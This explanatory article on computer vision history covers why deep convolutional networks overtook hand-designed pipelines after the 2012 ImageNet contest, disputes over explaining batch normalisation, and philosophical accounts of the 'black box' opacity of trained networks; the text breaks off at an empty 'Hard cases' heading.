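# Why deep networks outperformed older methods before anyone could explain them, and the "black box" problem

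## How did computers recognise images before deep learning, and what is a convolutional network?

In deep learning, a programmer sets up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training procedure sets those values using examples. This replaces most of what the programmer would otherwise write by hand. In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network that had just won the main yearly contest in naming the objects in photographs, well ahead of methods designed largely by engineers. Most of the field switched to such networks within a couple of years. Their makers could explain how they had trained them, but could say much less about why they worked so well or what they had learned. Such a system is called a "black box" because anyone can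 observe its inputs and outputs, but nobody understands how it gets from one to the other.

### Learning from labelled photographs

In supervised learning, people first collect examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs labelled with the object they show, and a program adjusts itself until its answers come close to those labels. These examples make up the training set. A program that had merely stored the training photographs and their labels could label them all correctly, so researchers hold back other photographs, the test set, and report the error rate, which is the share of test photographs that the program gets wrong. Generalisation means doing well on examples that were not in the training set.

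The 2012 contest drew on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. The contest used 1,000 categories, with more than 1.2 million photographs for training, 100,000 for testing and 50,000 for validation, which let entrants try out settings without using the test set. The organisers published the test photographs without their labels, and entrants sent their programs' answers to a server for scoring (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

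Each photograph carried only one label, which is awkward when it shows a strawberry and an apple and the label is "strawberry". A program has no way of telling which of the two to name. So the organisers allowed five guesses per photograph and counted the answer as correct if any of the five matched:

top-5 error = (test photographs whose label is missing from the five guesses) ÷ (all test photographs)

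Guessing five different labels at random would give a top-5 error of 99.5%. Top-1 error is stricter, since it is based only on the first guess. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the entries ranked in the same order on both measures, and from 2012 the contest used only top-5 error. Top-5 error is lenient, however, because one correct guess counts as a success even if the other four are far off.

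The error rate is hard to train on because a tiny change to the program usually leaves every answer the same, so the error rate does not show whether the change helped. Training instead lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the program's answers are on the training set and that changes with even a slight adjustment. If the program gives each category a probability, the usual loss for one photograph is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, and 6.9 when the program spreads the probability evenly over 1,000 categories. Training tries to lower the average loss over all the training photographs, in the hope that the error on the test set will also fall, though this is not guaranteed.

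### The older pipeline

Before 2012 the strongest entries worked in stages. Most began with SIFT descriptors, and a popular version then combined them into a Fisher vector. A team using that version won in 2011. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) describes the method in full and tests it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller collection of about 10,000 photographs in 20 categories.

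The computer first cuts the photograph into small overlapping patches, 24 pixels square, taking a new one every 4 pixels and repeating this at five scales. One photograph yields about 10,000 of them. It then turns each patch into a SIFT descriptor (the letters stand for scale-invariant feature transform), a list of 128 numbers, by a fixed procedure:

1. At each point in the patch, work out how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction.
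2. Divide the patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells. In each cell, add up the steepness separately for eight directions, which makes 16 × 8 = 128 totals.
3. Scale the list to a standard length, so that raising the contrast of the photograph leaves the numbers unchanged. Brightening the whole photograph makes no difference either, because the procedure uses only differences between neighbouring pixels.

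Next comes the pooling of those 10,000 descriptors into one description of the photograph. Sánchez and colleagues shortened each descriptor from 128 numbers to 64 with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the combinations of numbers along which the data vary most. They then fitted 256 bell-shaped clusters (Gaussians) to about a million descriptors. Each cluster serves as a prototype of some common kind of patch. An older method, the bag of visual words, simply counted how many of a photograph's descriptors fell near each prototype. The Fisher vector also records how far they lie from the prototype's centre, on average, and how widely they scatter around it. For prototype *k*, the part that records distance from the centre is

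(1 / (*T* √*w*ₖ)) × Σₜ γₜ(*k*) (*x*ₜ − μₖ) / σₖ

Here *x*ₜ is one of the photograph's *T* descriptors and γₜ(*k*) is the degree to which it belongs to prototype *k*, which has centre μₖ, spread σₖ and overall weight *w*ₖ. Because the formula sums over all the descriptors, the resulting vector doesn't record where in the photograph each patch was. To keep a little of the layout, the researchers computed the vector four times, for the whole photograph and for its top, middle and bottom strips. This gives 64 × 2 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 numbers per photograph.

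The computer first uses the labels at this stage. For each category, it trains a linear support vector machine, which multiplies each of the 131,072 numbers by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training picks the weights so that photographs of boats, for example, score higher than the rest by some margin. The program guesses the categories with the highest scores.

So engineers designed the patches and the SIFT procedure, an automatic fit to unlabelled data supplied the prototypes, and the labels determined only the weights of the final classifier. Learning from labels took just 2% of the roughly two hours that Sánchez and colleagues' system ran on one processor. Computing and shortening the descriptors took 65%, the Fisher vectors 25%, and fitting the prototypes and the shortening step 8%. Much of the progress came from trial and error. Replacing each entry of the Fisher vector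 with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign, raised the system's average precision from 49.6% to 57.9% (the measure rewards ranking photographs that contain the object above those that do not). Other settings varied from team to team; *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a version with 80 numbers per descriptor and eight image areas.

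This pipeline was not transparent, even though people designed it. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) classed both Fisher vector classifiers and deep networks as "black box" predictors, because both place several non-linear steps between the pixels and the score. An engineer could give a reason for each stage, but explaining why a particular photograph scored high for "boat" meant tracing a sum of 131,072 terms back through the prototypes to the patches.

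### A neural network from its parts

A neural network starts from the same arithmetic as the linear classifier. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The 2012 network used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, *x*), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 1 and −1 and no bias, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is 1 and the unit outputs 1.

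Many units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The ReLU makes stacking layers worthwhile, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Without a non-linear step between them, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not. "Deep" means that a network has many layers. The 2012 network was small by later standards, with eight layers that had weights, about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights.

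The weights start out random, and gradient descent improves them. For each weight *w*, the computer works out the derivative of the loss *L*, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new *w* = old *w* − ε × d*L*/d*w*

The step size ε is called the learning rate. Suppose a network had one weight and its loss were (*w* − 3)², which is lowest at *w* = 3. Starting from 0, the derivative is −6, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. There the derivative is −4.8, so the weight moves to 1.08, and it continues towards 3 in shrinking steps. A real network updates all its weights at once. The backpropagation algorithm makes this practical by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first, which gives every derivative in one pass.

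Computing the loss over 1.2 million photographs before each step would be very slow, so Krizhevsky and colleagues estimated it from batches of 128. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training went through the whole set roughly 90 times, or about 840,000 steps, and took five to six days on two graphics processors. They also adjusted the learning rate by hand, cutting it to a tenth whenever the error on the validation set stopped improving, which they did three times.

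### Convolution by hand

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers. In a black-and-white one, each pixel typically has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white. A convolutional layer runs small grids of weights, its filters, over this larger grid. At each position the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath it and adds up the products. Here is a filter of nine weights with two patches to try it on, using 0 for dark and 1 for bright:

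```
  filter        edge patch     uniform patch
-1   0   1      0   0   1       1   1   1
-1   0   1      0   0   1       1   1   1
-1   0   1      0   0   1       1   1   1
```

On the edge patch each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, and the three rows together give 3. On the uniform patch each row gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the total is 0, as it would be for a uniform patch of any brightness. A horizontal edge gives 0 as well, because each of its rows is uniform. An edge that goes from bright to dark, with rows of 1, 0, 0, gives −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. Filter and ReLU together therefore pick out vertical edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right. (Strictly, mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it. Neural network software mostly skips the flip, which hardly matters when training sets the weights anyway.)

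*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) lists this old filter as the Prewitt operator. One row is enough to measure the difference between left and right, but the book shows that using three reduces the effect of noise. Birchfield scaled the one-row and three-row versions to respond equally to a clean edge. On an edge-free patch of pure noise, the one-row version's outputs then had a standard deviation of 20.9, compared with 12.3 for the three-row version.

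The outputs at all positions form a grid called a feature map. If every row of a picture is 0 0 0 1 1 1, every row of its feature map is 0 3 3 0, and the high values mark the edge. A convolutional layer has many filters and makes one map from each. The first layer of the 2012 network had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels (red, green and blue). Each filter had only 363 weights because it used the same weights at every position. Filters in the second layer take the first layer's maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a corner, and later layers combine those combinations.

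The network applies a step called pooling between some of these layers. Max pooling replaces each small neighbourhood of a feature map with its largest value. A 2 by 2 block containing 0, 3, 0 and 0 becomes a single 3, wherever in the block the 3 sits. This shrinks the map and makes small shifts in the position of an edge matter less. Krizhevsky and colleagues used 3 by 3 neighbourhoods spaced two positions apart, so they overlapped.

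Three fully connected layers followed the five convolutional layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes every output of the previous layer as input. The last layer had 1,000 units, one for each category, and their outputs were the class scores. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first category is the right one, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.4, and backpropagation starts from that loss.

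### What the labels can change

Engineers still make design choices for a convolutional network, such as the number of layers, the size of the filters and where to pool, but training sets the weights. In the older methods, people chose the −1, 0, 1 of the Prewitt filter and designed the brightness differences used in SIFT. The 96 first-layer filters of the 2012 network began as random numbers, and training turned them into edge and stripe detectors at various angles, along with some coloured blobs.

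In the older pipeline, a wrong answer on a training photograph could change only the final classifier. SIFT works on brightness, so it discarded colour before any learning from labels began, and more labelled photographs could not recover it. Sánchez and colleagues recovered some of it by adding a second hand-designed descriptor, for colour, and averaging the two classifiers' scores with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which raised average precision from 61.8% to 63.9%. In a convolutional network, the correction from a wrong answer passes back from the class scores through every layer to the first filters. If colour helps to lower the loss, the filters can learn to use it without anyone designing them to.

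## How large was the lead, and what did the winners know about why they won?

Convolutional networks were in commercial use long before 2012. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. Training took three days on 7,291 images. An earlier version had used 18 hand-designed filters, but the 1989 network learned its filters as well, through backpropagation. Its successors became known as LeNet. From June 1996 NCR, a maker of bank machinery, put such a network into cheque-reading machines. By one estimate, these machines were reading 20 million cheques a day in 2001, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States. Hand-designed components still found the amount on each cheque and split it into separate characters for the network to read. The 1998 version of the network had about 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as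 the 2012 network.

LeCun had tested his reason for preferring convolution. In another 1989 study, he compared five small networks on 480 tiny images of digits, using 320 for training and 160 for testing. All five labelled every training image correctly. On the test images, a single-layer network with 2,570 free parameters got 80% right, while a network with two convolutional layers and 1,060 free parameters got 98.4%. LeCun concluded that reducing the number of free parameters improves generalisation. The network that later won the ImageNet contest had 60 million parameters, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

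### Why researchers lost interest

Most researchers turned away from neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s. In *Communications of the ACM* in 2017, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was himself a sceptic, recalled an old joke that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Pascal Fua, head of a computer vision laboratory, told RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2020) that when he began his doctorate he heard that neural networks did not work and he should not touch them.

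Support vector machines had a mathematical advantage. Their loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. The loss of a neural network can have many separate valleys, and nobody could guarantee that gradient descent would end in a good one. Neural networks also had few strong results on the benchmarks that vision researchers cared about. Malik told Geoffrey Hinton that he would need results on those researchers' own real-world datasets to convince them.

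### The 2012 result

Hinton's team at the University of Toronto entered the 2012 ImageNet contest as "SuperVision". Their network is now usually called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. Some sources give its top-5 error as 15.3% and others as 16.4%, because the team submitted two versions. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* lists both, along with results for single networks that the team measured on the validation photographs:

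| System | Training photographs | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Contest set, 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Five networks, averaged | Contest set | 16.4% |
| One larger network, trained first on all of ImageNet | 15 million, then contest set | 16.6% |
| The five plus two of the larger kind, averaged | Both | 15.3% |
| Runner-up: several Fisher vector classifiers, averaged | Contest set | 26.2% |

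Averaging helps because networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes. The fairest comparison is between the winners' 16.4% error rate and the runner-up's 26.2%, since both systems averaged several classifiers and used only the contest's photographs. The lead was then 9.8 percentage points, or about 9,800 of the 100,000 test photographs. Extra data widened the lead by only 1.1 points, and a single network would still have beaten the runner-up by 8.

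Chance can't explain a gap this large. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test photographs and rescored the entries on each, which gave a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.0% to 16.8% for the Toronto entry and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The next two teams, at 27.0% and 27.1%, also used Fisher vectors. The previous year's winner had scored 25.8% on a slightly different set of categories, so the older methods seem to have made little or no progress in a year.

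The Toronto team found a similar gap on other versions of ImageNet. On the 2010 contest's test set, the network's top-5 error was 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published result, which again came from Fisher vectors. On a much harder version with 10,184 categories, its error was 40.9%, against 60.9%.

The winning error kept falling. These are the best results that used only the contest's own training photographs:

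| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | Hand-designed features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe and a partner | Fisher vectors, support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Deeper convolutional network (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% |

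The organisers changed some of the categories before 2012 but not after, so the last three rows are directly comparable. Other teams quickly switched to convolutional networks. Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used these networks. In 2014 almost all teams did. Krizhevsky and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that by 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three since their win, to a level "quite close to human performance". The classification contest ended in 2017.

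An average over 1,000 categories hides large differences between them. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved in each category. These scores averaged 94.6%, but the easiest and hardest categories were still 41 points apart.

### Was it only one contest?

According to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, the first deep learning products for understanding speech, including the voice assistant Google Now, came out in 2012, and programs that identify the contents of photographs soon followed.

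Malik recalled that the audience at the 2012 vision workshop admired the ImageNet result but argued about how general it was. They asked whether it would carry over to object detection, where a program must find each object and draw a box around it. They also asked whether the result was fragile or other groups could reproduce it, and why gradient descent should find a good solution at all. Sceptics and believers both went back to their laboratories to investigate these questions.

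Malik's own group at Berkeley answered the detection question with R-CNN in 2013. R-CNN uses a procedure from older vision research to propose regions of the photograph that might contain an object, and a convolutional network then examines each region. A detection usually counts as correct if the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. The score is mean average precision, which falls when a program misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. On the ImageNet detection test, R-CNN scored 31.4%. That year's contest winner, which relied mostly on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a network only to rescore its detections, scored 22.6%.

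That comparison slightly overstates R-CNN's advantage, because its makers also trained it on the photographs from the classification contest, which the winner had not used. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated from other entries that such extra training data added about 1 to 4 points. Even after subtracting 4, R-CNN would be almost 5 points ahead. In 2014 the winning score rose to 43.9%, and Russakovsky and colleagues attributed most of that improvement to better methods.

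R-CNN also reused a network that had learned to name objects, this time to help find them. The Toronto team had seen signs that this could work when they examined the last layer before the class scores, which turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers. For a test photograph of a dog or an elephant, the training photographs with the closest numbers showed the same animal in many different poses, although the pictures generally did not match pixel by pixel. Reusing a trained network on a new task, known as transfer learning, is now routine enough that Birchfield gives it a chapter in his 2026 textbook. He says that by the time his previous textbook came out in 2018, after 12 years of writing, deep learning had overtaken nearly all of the old methods. Outside vision, deep networks did not take the lead in some areas, such as tabular data (the rows and columns of a spreadsheet).

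### What the makers could say

The Toronto team could say which of their choices had helped because they had measured the effect of most of them. Letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap lowered the top-5 error by 0.3 percentage points. Weakening a unit's output when other units at the same position were very active lowered it by 1.2 points. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the top-1 error by about 2 points, even though each convolutional layer held no more than 1% of the parameters. The team concluded that depth was important.

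Such a test shows that a network with the layer does better than one without it, but not what the layer computes or why eight layers should suit photographs better than seven. Sometimes a measurement went against the usual explanation. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, was supposed to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training set closely but does worse on new examples. The team reported, without explaining why, that weight decay also lowered the error on the training set and that the network needed it to learn.

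The network was too big for one graphics processor, so the team split it between two that exchanged information only at certain layers. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, the first-layer filters on one processor mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it. The team had not designed this division and attributed it to the limited connections between the two halves.

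The winners did give reasons for some of their choices. They used dropout, which sets the output of each unit in certain layers to zero with a probability of one half during training. They argued that this stops units from depending on particular other units, and they found substantial overfitting without it. Five years later, Malik wrote that dropout was "not so crucial any more" and that fears of overfitting had been overblown. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler, who founded Clarifai, and Rob Fergus had said that nobody knew why these networks did so well.

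In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recalled that the leading computer vision conference had turned down a paper by LeCun and his collaborators at about the time of the contest. The reviewers' stated objection was that it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from people who shared LeCun's views, but Malik, who was on the other side, remembered much the same climate. The objection had some substance, since engineers could give a reason for each step of SIFT but hardly any for the filters that training produced. But it failed as a guide to which approach would recognise objects better.

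### Batch normalisation: a method that outlived its explanation

Sometimes a method's inventors did have an explanation for why it worked, but it was probably wrong. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which speeds up training and makes it more stable, in *Batch Normalization* (2015). In the paper's subtitle, they attributed the faster training to "reducing internal covariate shift". By 2018 most deep learning models used the method by default.

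Batch normalisation acts on the outputs of a unit before they pass through the ReLU or another non-linear function. For each batch of training examples, a unit produces a list of values, one per example (or several, in a convolutional layer). For each value *x*, the computer subtracts the batch's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that training adjusts like any other weights:

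*x̂* = (*x* − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

*y* = γ*x̂* + β

Here σ² is the variance of the batch and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four photographs. The mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers raises the outputs to 12, 14, 16 and 18, the normalised values stay the same.

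This example makes Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation seem natural. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, but training changes those layers at every step, so the layer has to keep adapting to inputs whose typical values shift. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training, and that batch normalisation speeds training up by holding the inputs' mean and variance steady.

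Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this by making the layer inputs unsteady again. They trained three versions of a network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset: one plain, one with batch normalisation, and one with batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise changed the mean and variance of every unit's outputs differently at each training step. If steady inputs caused the benefit, the noisy version should have lost it. Instead, it trained almost as well as the version with batch normalisation alone and much better than the plain network, although its layer inputs were less steady than the plain network's. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all.

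One could reply that the mean and variance are a poor measure of the shift that matters. So Santurkar and colleagues tried a second measure, based on what a layer has to learn. They calculated the gradient for one layer's weights (the list of derivatives that tells training how to change them), then updated all the earlier layers and calculated it again on the same batch. If *G* is the first gradient and *G*′ the second, the shift is the distance between them:

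shift = ‖*G* − *G*′‖

A large value means that updating the earlier layers has made the layer's planned correction out of date. Batch normalisation should have reduced this number, but it often increased it. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network without non-linear functions, where the plain version had almost no shift. With batch normalisation, the two gradients were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained far better than the plain version.

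Their own explanation was that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A simple case shows why this would help. If a network has one weight and its loss is *a*(*w* − 3)², the derivative is 2*a*(*w* − 3), and one step of gradient descent with learning rate ε gives

new *w* − 3 = (1 − 2*a*ε) × (old *w* − 3)

The weight approaches 3 only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires a learning rate below 1/*a*. Any rate under 1 works when *a* = 1, but when *a* = 100 the slope changes a hundred times as fast, and any rate above 0.01 makes the weight overshoot by more each time. In a smoother loss the slope changes more slowly, so training can take larger steps. Santurkar and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed as they moved along its direction in real networks. It changed less with batch normalisation, by a factor of nearly 100, especially early in training.

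They also tried other ways of rescaling the outputs, which let the distributions of layer inputs shift even more than in a plain network. These worked about as well as batch normalisation and smoothed the loss to a similar degree, which is good evidence against the 2015 explanation. The case for smoothness is less complete, because it mainly concerns training speed, and batch normalisation also improved test accuracy. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the speed to normalisation, which lets training adjust the length and direction of the weights separately. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) lists several more effects under study, and *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) rejects another supposed benefit.

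The old explanation has survived in teaching. The main text of *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents batch normalisation as a remedy for internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives more weight to the smoothness explanation but describes the two as complementary, which is hard to reconcile with networks that trained well while their inputs shifted more. Readers of either book can use the method successfully because it works the same way whichever explanation they believe.

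### Alchemy and the steam engine

In December 2017, five months before Santurkar and colleagues posted their results, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made useful discoveries too, and Rahimi complained that the field was accumulating tricks that worked but that hardly anyone understood.

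LeCun, by then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agreed that researchers needed better understanding, but argued that inventing methods was just as much their job and usually came first. He noted that the telescope preceded the theory of optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. Theorists, he argued, tend to study simple things and take up complicated ones only once they matter in practice. He considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous, arguing that it had already led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees.

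LeCun's history is only partly convincing. The guarantees of support vector machines did attract people, but Malik recalled that neural networks had also done poorly on the benchmarks vision researchers used, and the Toronto team blamed a shortage of labelled data and computing power. The rival approach in vision wasn't especially theoretical either. Only the last stage of the Fisher vector pipeline was guaranteed to reach the lowest loss, and much of the rest came from trial and error.

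The steam engine is a better argument, at least in the order of events. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, James Watt patented his main improvement in 1769, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. If engineers had waited for Carnot's theory, they would have gone without useful engines for a century, and Carnot would have had less reason to think about them. Not every technology followed this order. Radio, which is on LeCun's list, came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted radio waves from his equations more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them.

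The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the engineers knew. Watt had no general theory of heat, but he knew what every part of his engine was for and what was wrong with Newcomen's. Newcomen's engine cooled its cylinder with water on every stroke, and much of the next stroke's steam then went into reheating the metal. Watt correctly diagnosed this problem and based his design on it, condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. Ioffe and Szegedy also began with a diagnosis and built something that worked, but later experiments contradicted their diagnosis. Nor could anyone say what each of the 60 million parameters in the 2012 network was for.

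Carnot's theory also gave engineers a limit on efficiency that they could not have found by tinkering. An ideal engine that takes in heat at temperature *T*₁ and gives off heat at *T*₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat it takes in into work. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, however well built the engine is. Engineers could also see from the formula that hotter steam would raise the limit. In 2017 deep learning engineers had no comparable formula for predicting, before training, how well a network would do on new photographs.

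*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a computer scientist's post about the dispute on the blog Windows on Theory, discusses cryptography instead. Its author often tells students that codemaking before modern theory resembled alchemy. That comparison is less comforting than LeCun's, because a cipher can seem to work for years while someone secretly reads the messages, whereas an engine that pumps water plainly works, whatever its builder believes about heat.

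## What exactly could nobody explain?

When people called deep networks black boxes, they could mean any of four gaps in what anyone knew:

- Why does this way of training produce networks that generalise?
- What computation does a trained network carry out?
- Why did it give one particular output?
- Are its reasons good ones?

In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) complained that many vision researchers used these networks as a black box, with only a very vague idea of why they worked. Hadji and Wildes wanted to know exactly what the filters had learned and why some designs worked better than others. Someone could answer either question without making progress on the other.

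### Four questions about one network

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* examines a deep network that recognised the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007 with excellent test accuracy. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded the borders of the others. The padding around aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. To see what the network relied on, the researchers divided its score for each photograph among the pixels and displayed the shares as a heatmap. They looked through heatmaps from all 20 categories and noticed nothing odd about the padding. A program then sorted the heatmaps into groups by similarity, and this revealed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

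Each heatmap showed, at least roughly, why the network produced one output, but looking at many of them did not reveal what the network computed in general. A linear model applies the same weights to every photograph, whereas a non-linear model can rely on different features each time, such as the sails of one ship and the wheelhouse of another. Conversely, someone who knows that the network can use padding still has to check whether it did so for a particular photograph or responded to the wings.

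A complete theory of why networks generalise would not have revealed the padding either. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the padding helped the network on them too, and the theory would have correctly predicted a good test score.

Blue padding might be an acceptable reason to answer "aeroplane" if the classifier only has to sort this one collection, but not if it has to find aeroplanes on a runway. To judge that, a person has to know where the padding came from and what the network will be used for, and neither fact is in the weights.

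### Nothing need be secret

Anyone with a trained network's file can read every weight in it. Researchers can also record every unit's output, every gradient and the loss throughout training, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They conclude that the central challenge is complexity rather than opacity. The rule for updating the weights is simple, but its effects depend on millions of interacting quantities and on data that nobody knows how to describe simply. Someone who read the 60 million parameters of the 2012 network at one a second would need nearly two years and would still not know how the network recognised a dog.

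Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden, but others use the word more broadly. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On that definition, complexity is one of the causes of opacity. The disagreement is mostly about a word, but the cause matters because different causes have different remedies, as Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*.

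In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep some systems secret. Most people lack the expertise to read code. Even experts struggle with the scale of machine learning, because people do not reason by calculating over very many quantities at once. Publishing a system reduces secrecy and education builds expertise, but neither would have helped the Toronto team, who had all the weights of their network and as much expertise as anyone. *Seeing without knowing*, an article about holding algorithms accountable, likewise warns against assuming that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works.

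### Opaque to whom, and at what level?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) argued that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could reproduce so many calculations.

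Beisbart objects that the definition does not settle which elements are relevant, and the same difficulty arises with the 2012 network. If the elements are its eight layers, an engineer can know what goes into each one and what comes out, so the network is not opaque. If they are single multiplications, nobody could know them all, because the first layer alone performs about 100 million for each photograph, which would take a person roughly three years at one a second. But it is hard to see why anyone would need to know them all.

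Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people may lack about a program. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the program carries out, and structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what model they wanted two standard software packages to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the results. Even a program without errors can go wrong on a balloon-borne telescope, where cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware.

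Creel notes that in a small enough network, a person could trace how every unit responds to a photograph. The trace would show how the code produced the answer, but not why the network classified the photograph correctly or how much each unit contributed. Programmers wrote the learning algorithm, but training produced the algorithm that classifies photographs, and nobody can state it as a set of rules. The network therefore lacks what Creel calls functional transparency, even though every step can be inspected.

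### What "interpretable" can mean

Computer scientists usually discuss these problems as questions of interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how a model works. Many use "explainability" to mean the same thing, but others reserve it for understanding how a system reached a particular result. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that help people understand either.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated three properties that might make a model transparent:

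- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** researchers understand the training algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

After a model is trained, a separate method can produce post-hoc explanations, such as heatmaps. These can be useful without showing how the model works. They can also mislead, so researchers ask about their faithfulness, or how closely they match what the model computes.

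*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the three properties as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Small examples make this doubtful. Anyone can work through a network with six weights by hand, but gradient descent still isn't guaranteed to find the best six. A weighted sum of three inputs named only A, B and C is even easier to calculate, but its parts mean nothing to the reader. Creel also objects to simulatability because following one input may show very little about the whole model. For example, it is easy to follow how a program responds to a faulty file with an error message, but this reveals nothing about how the program handles a good file.

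The terms remain unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept", and still sorts models by Lipton's three properties.

### Hard cases

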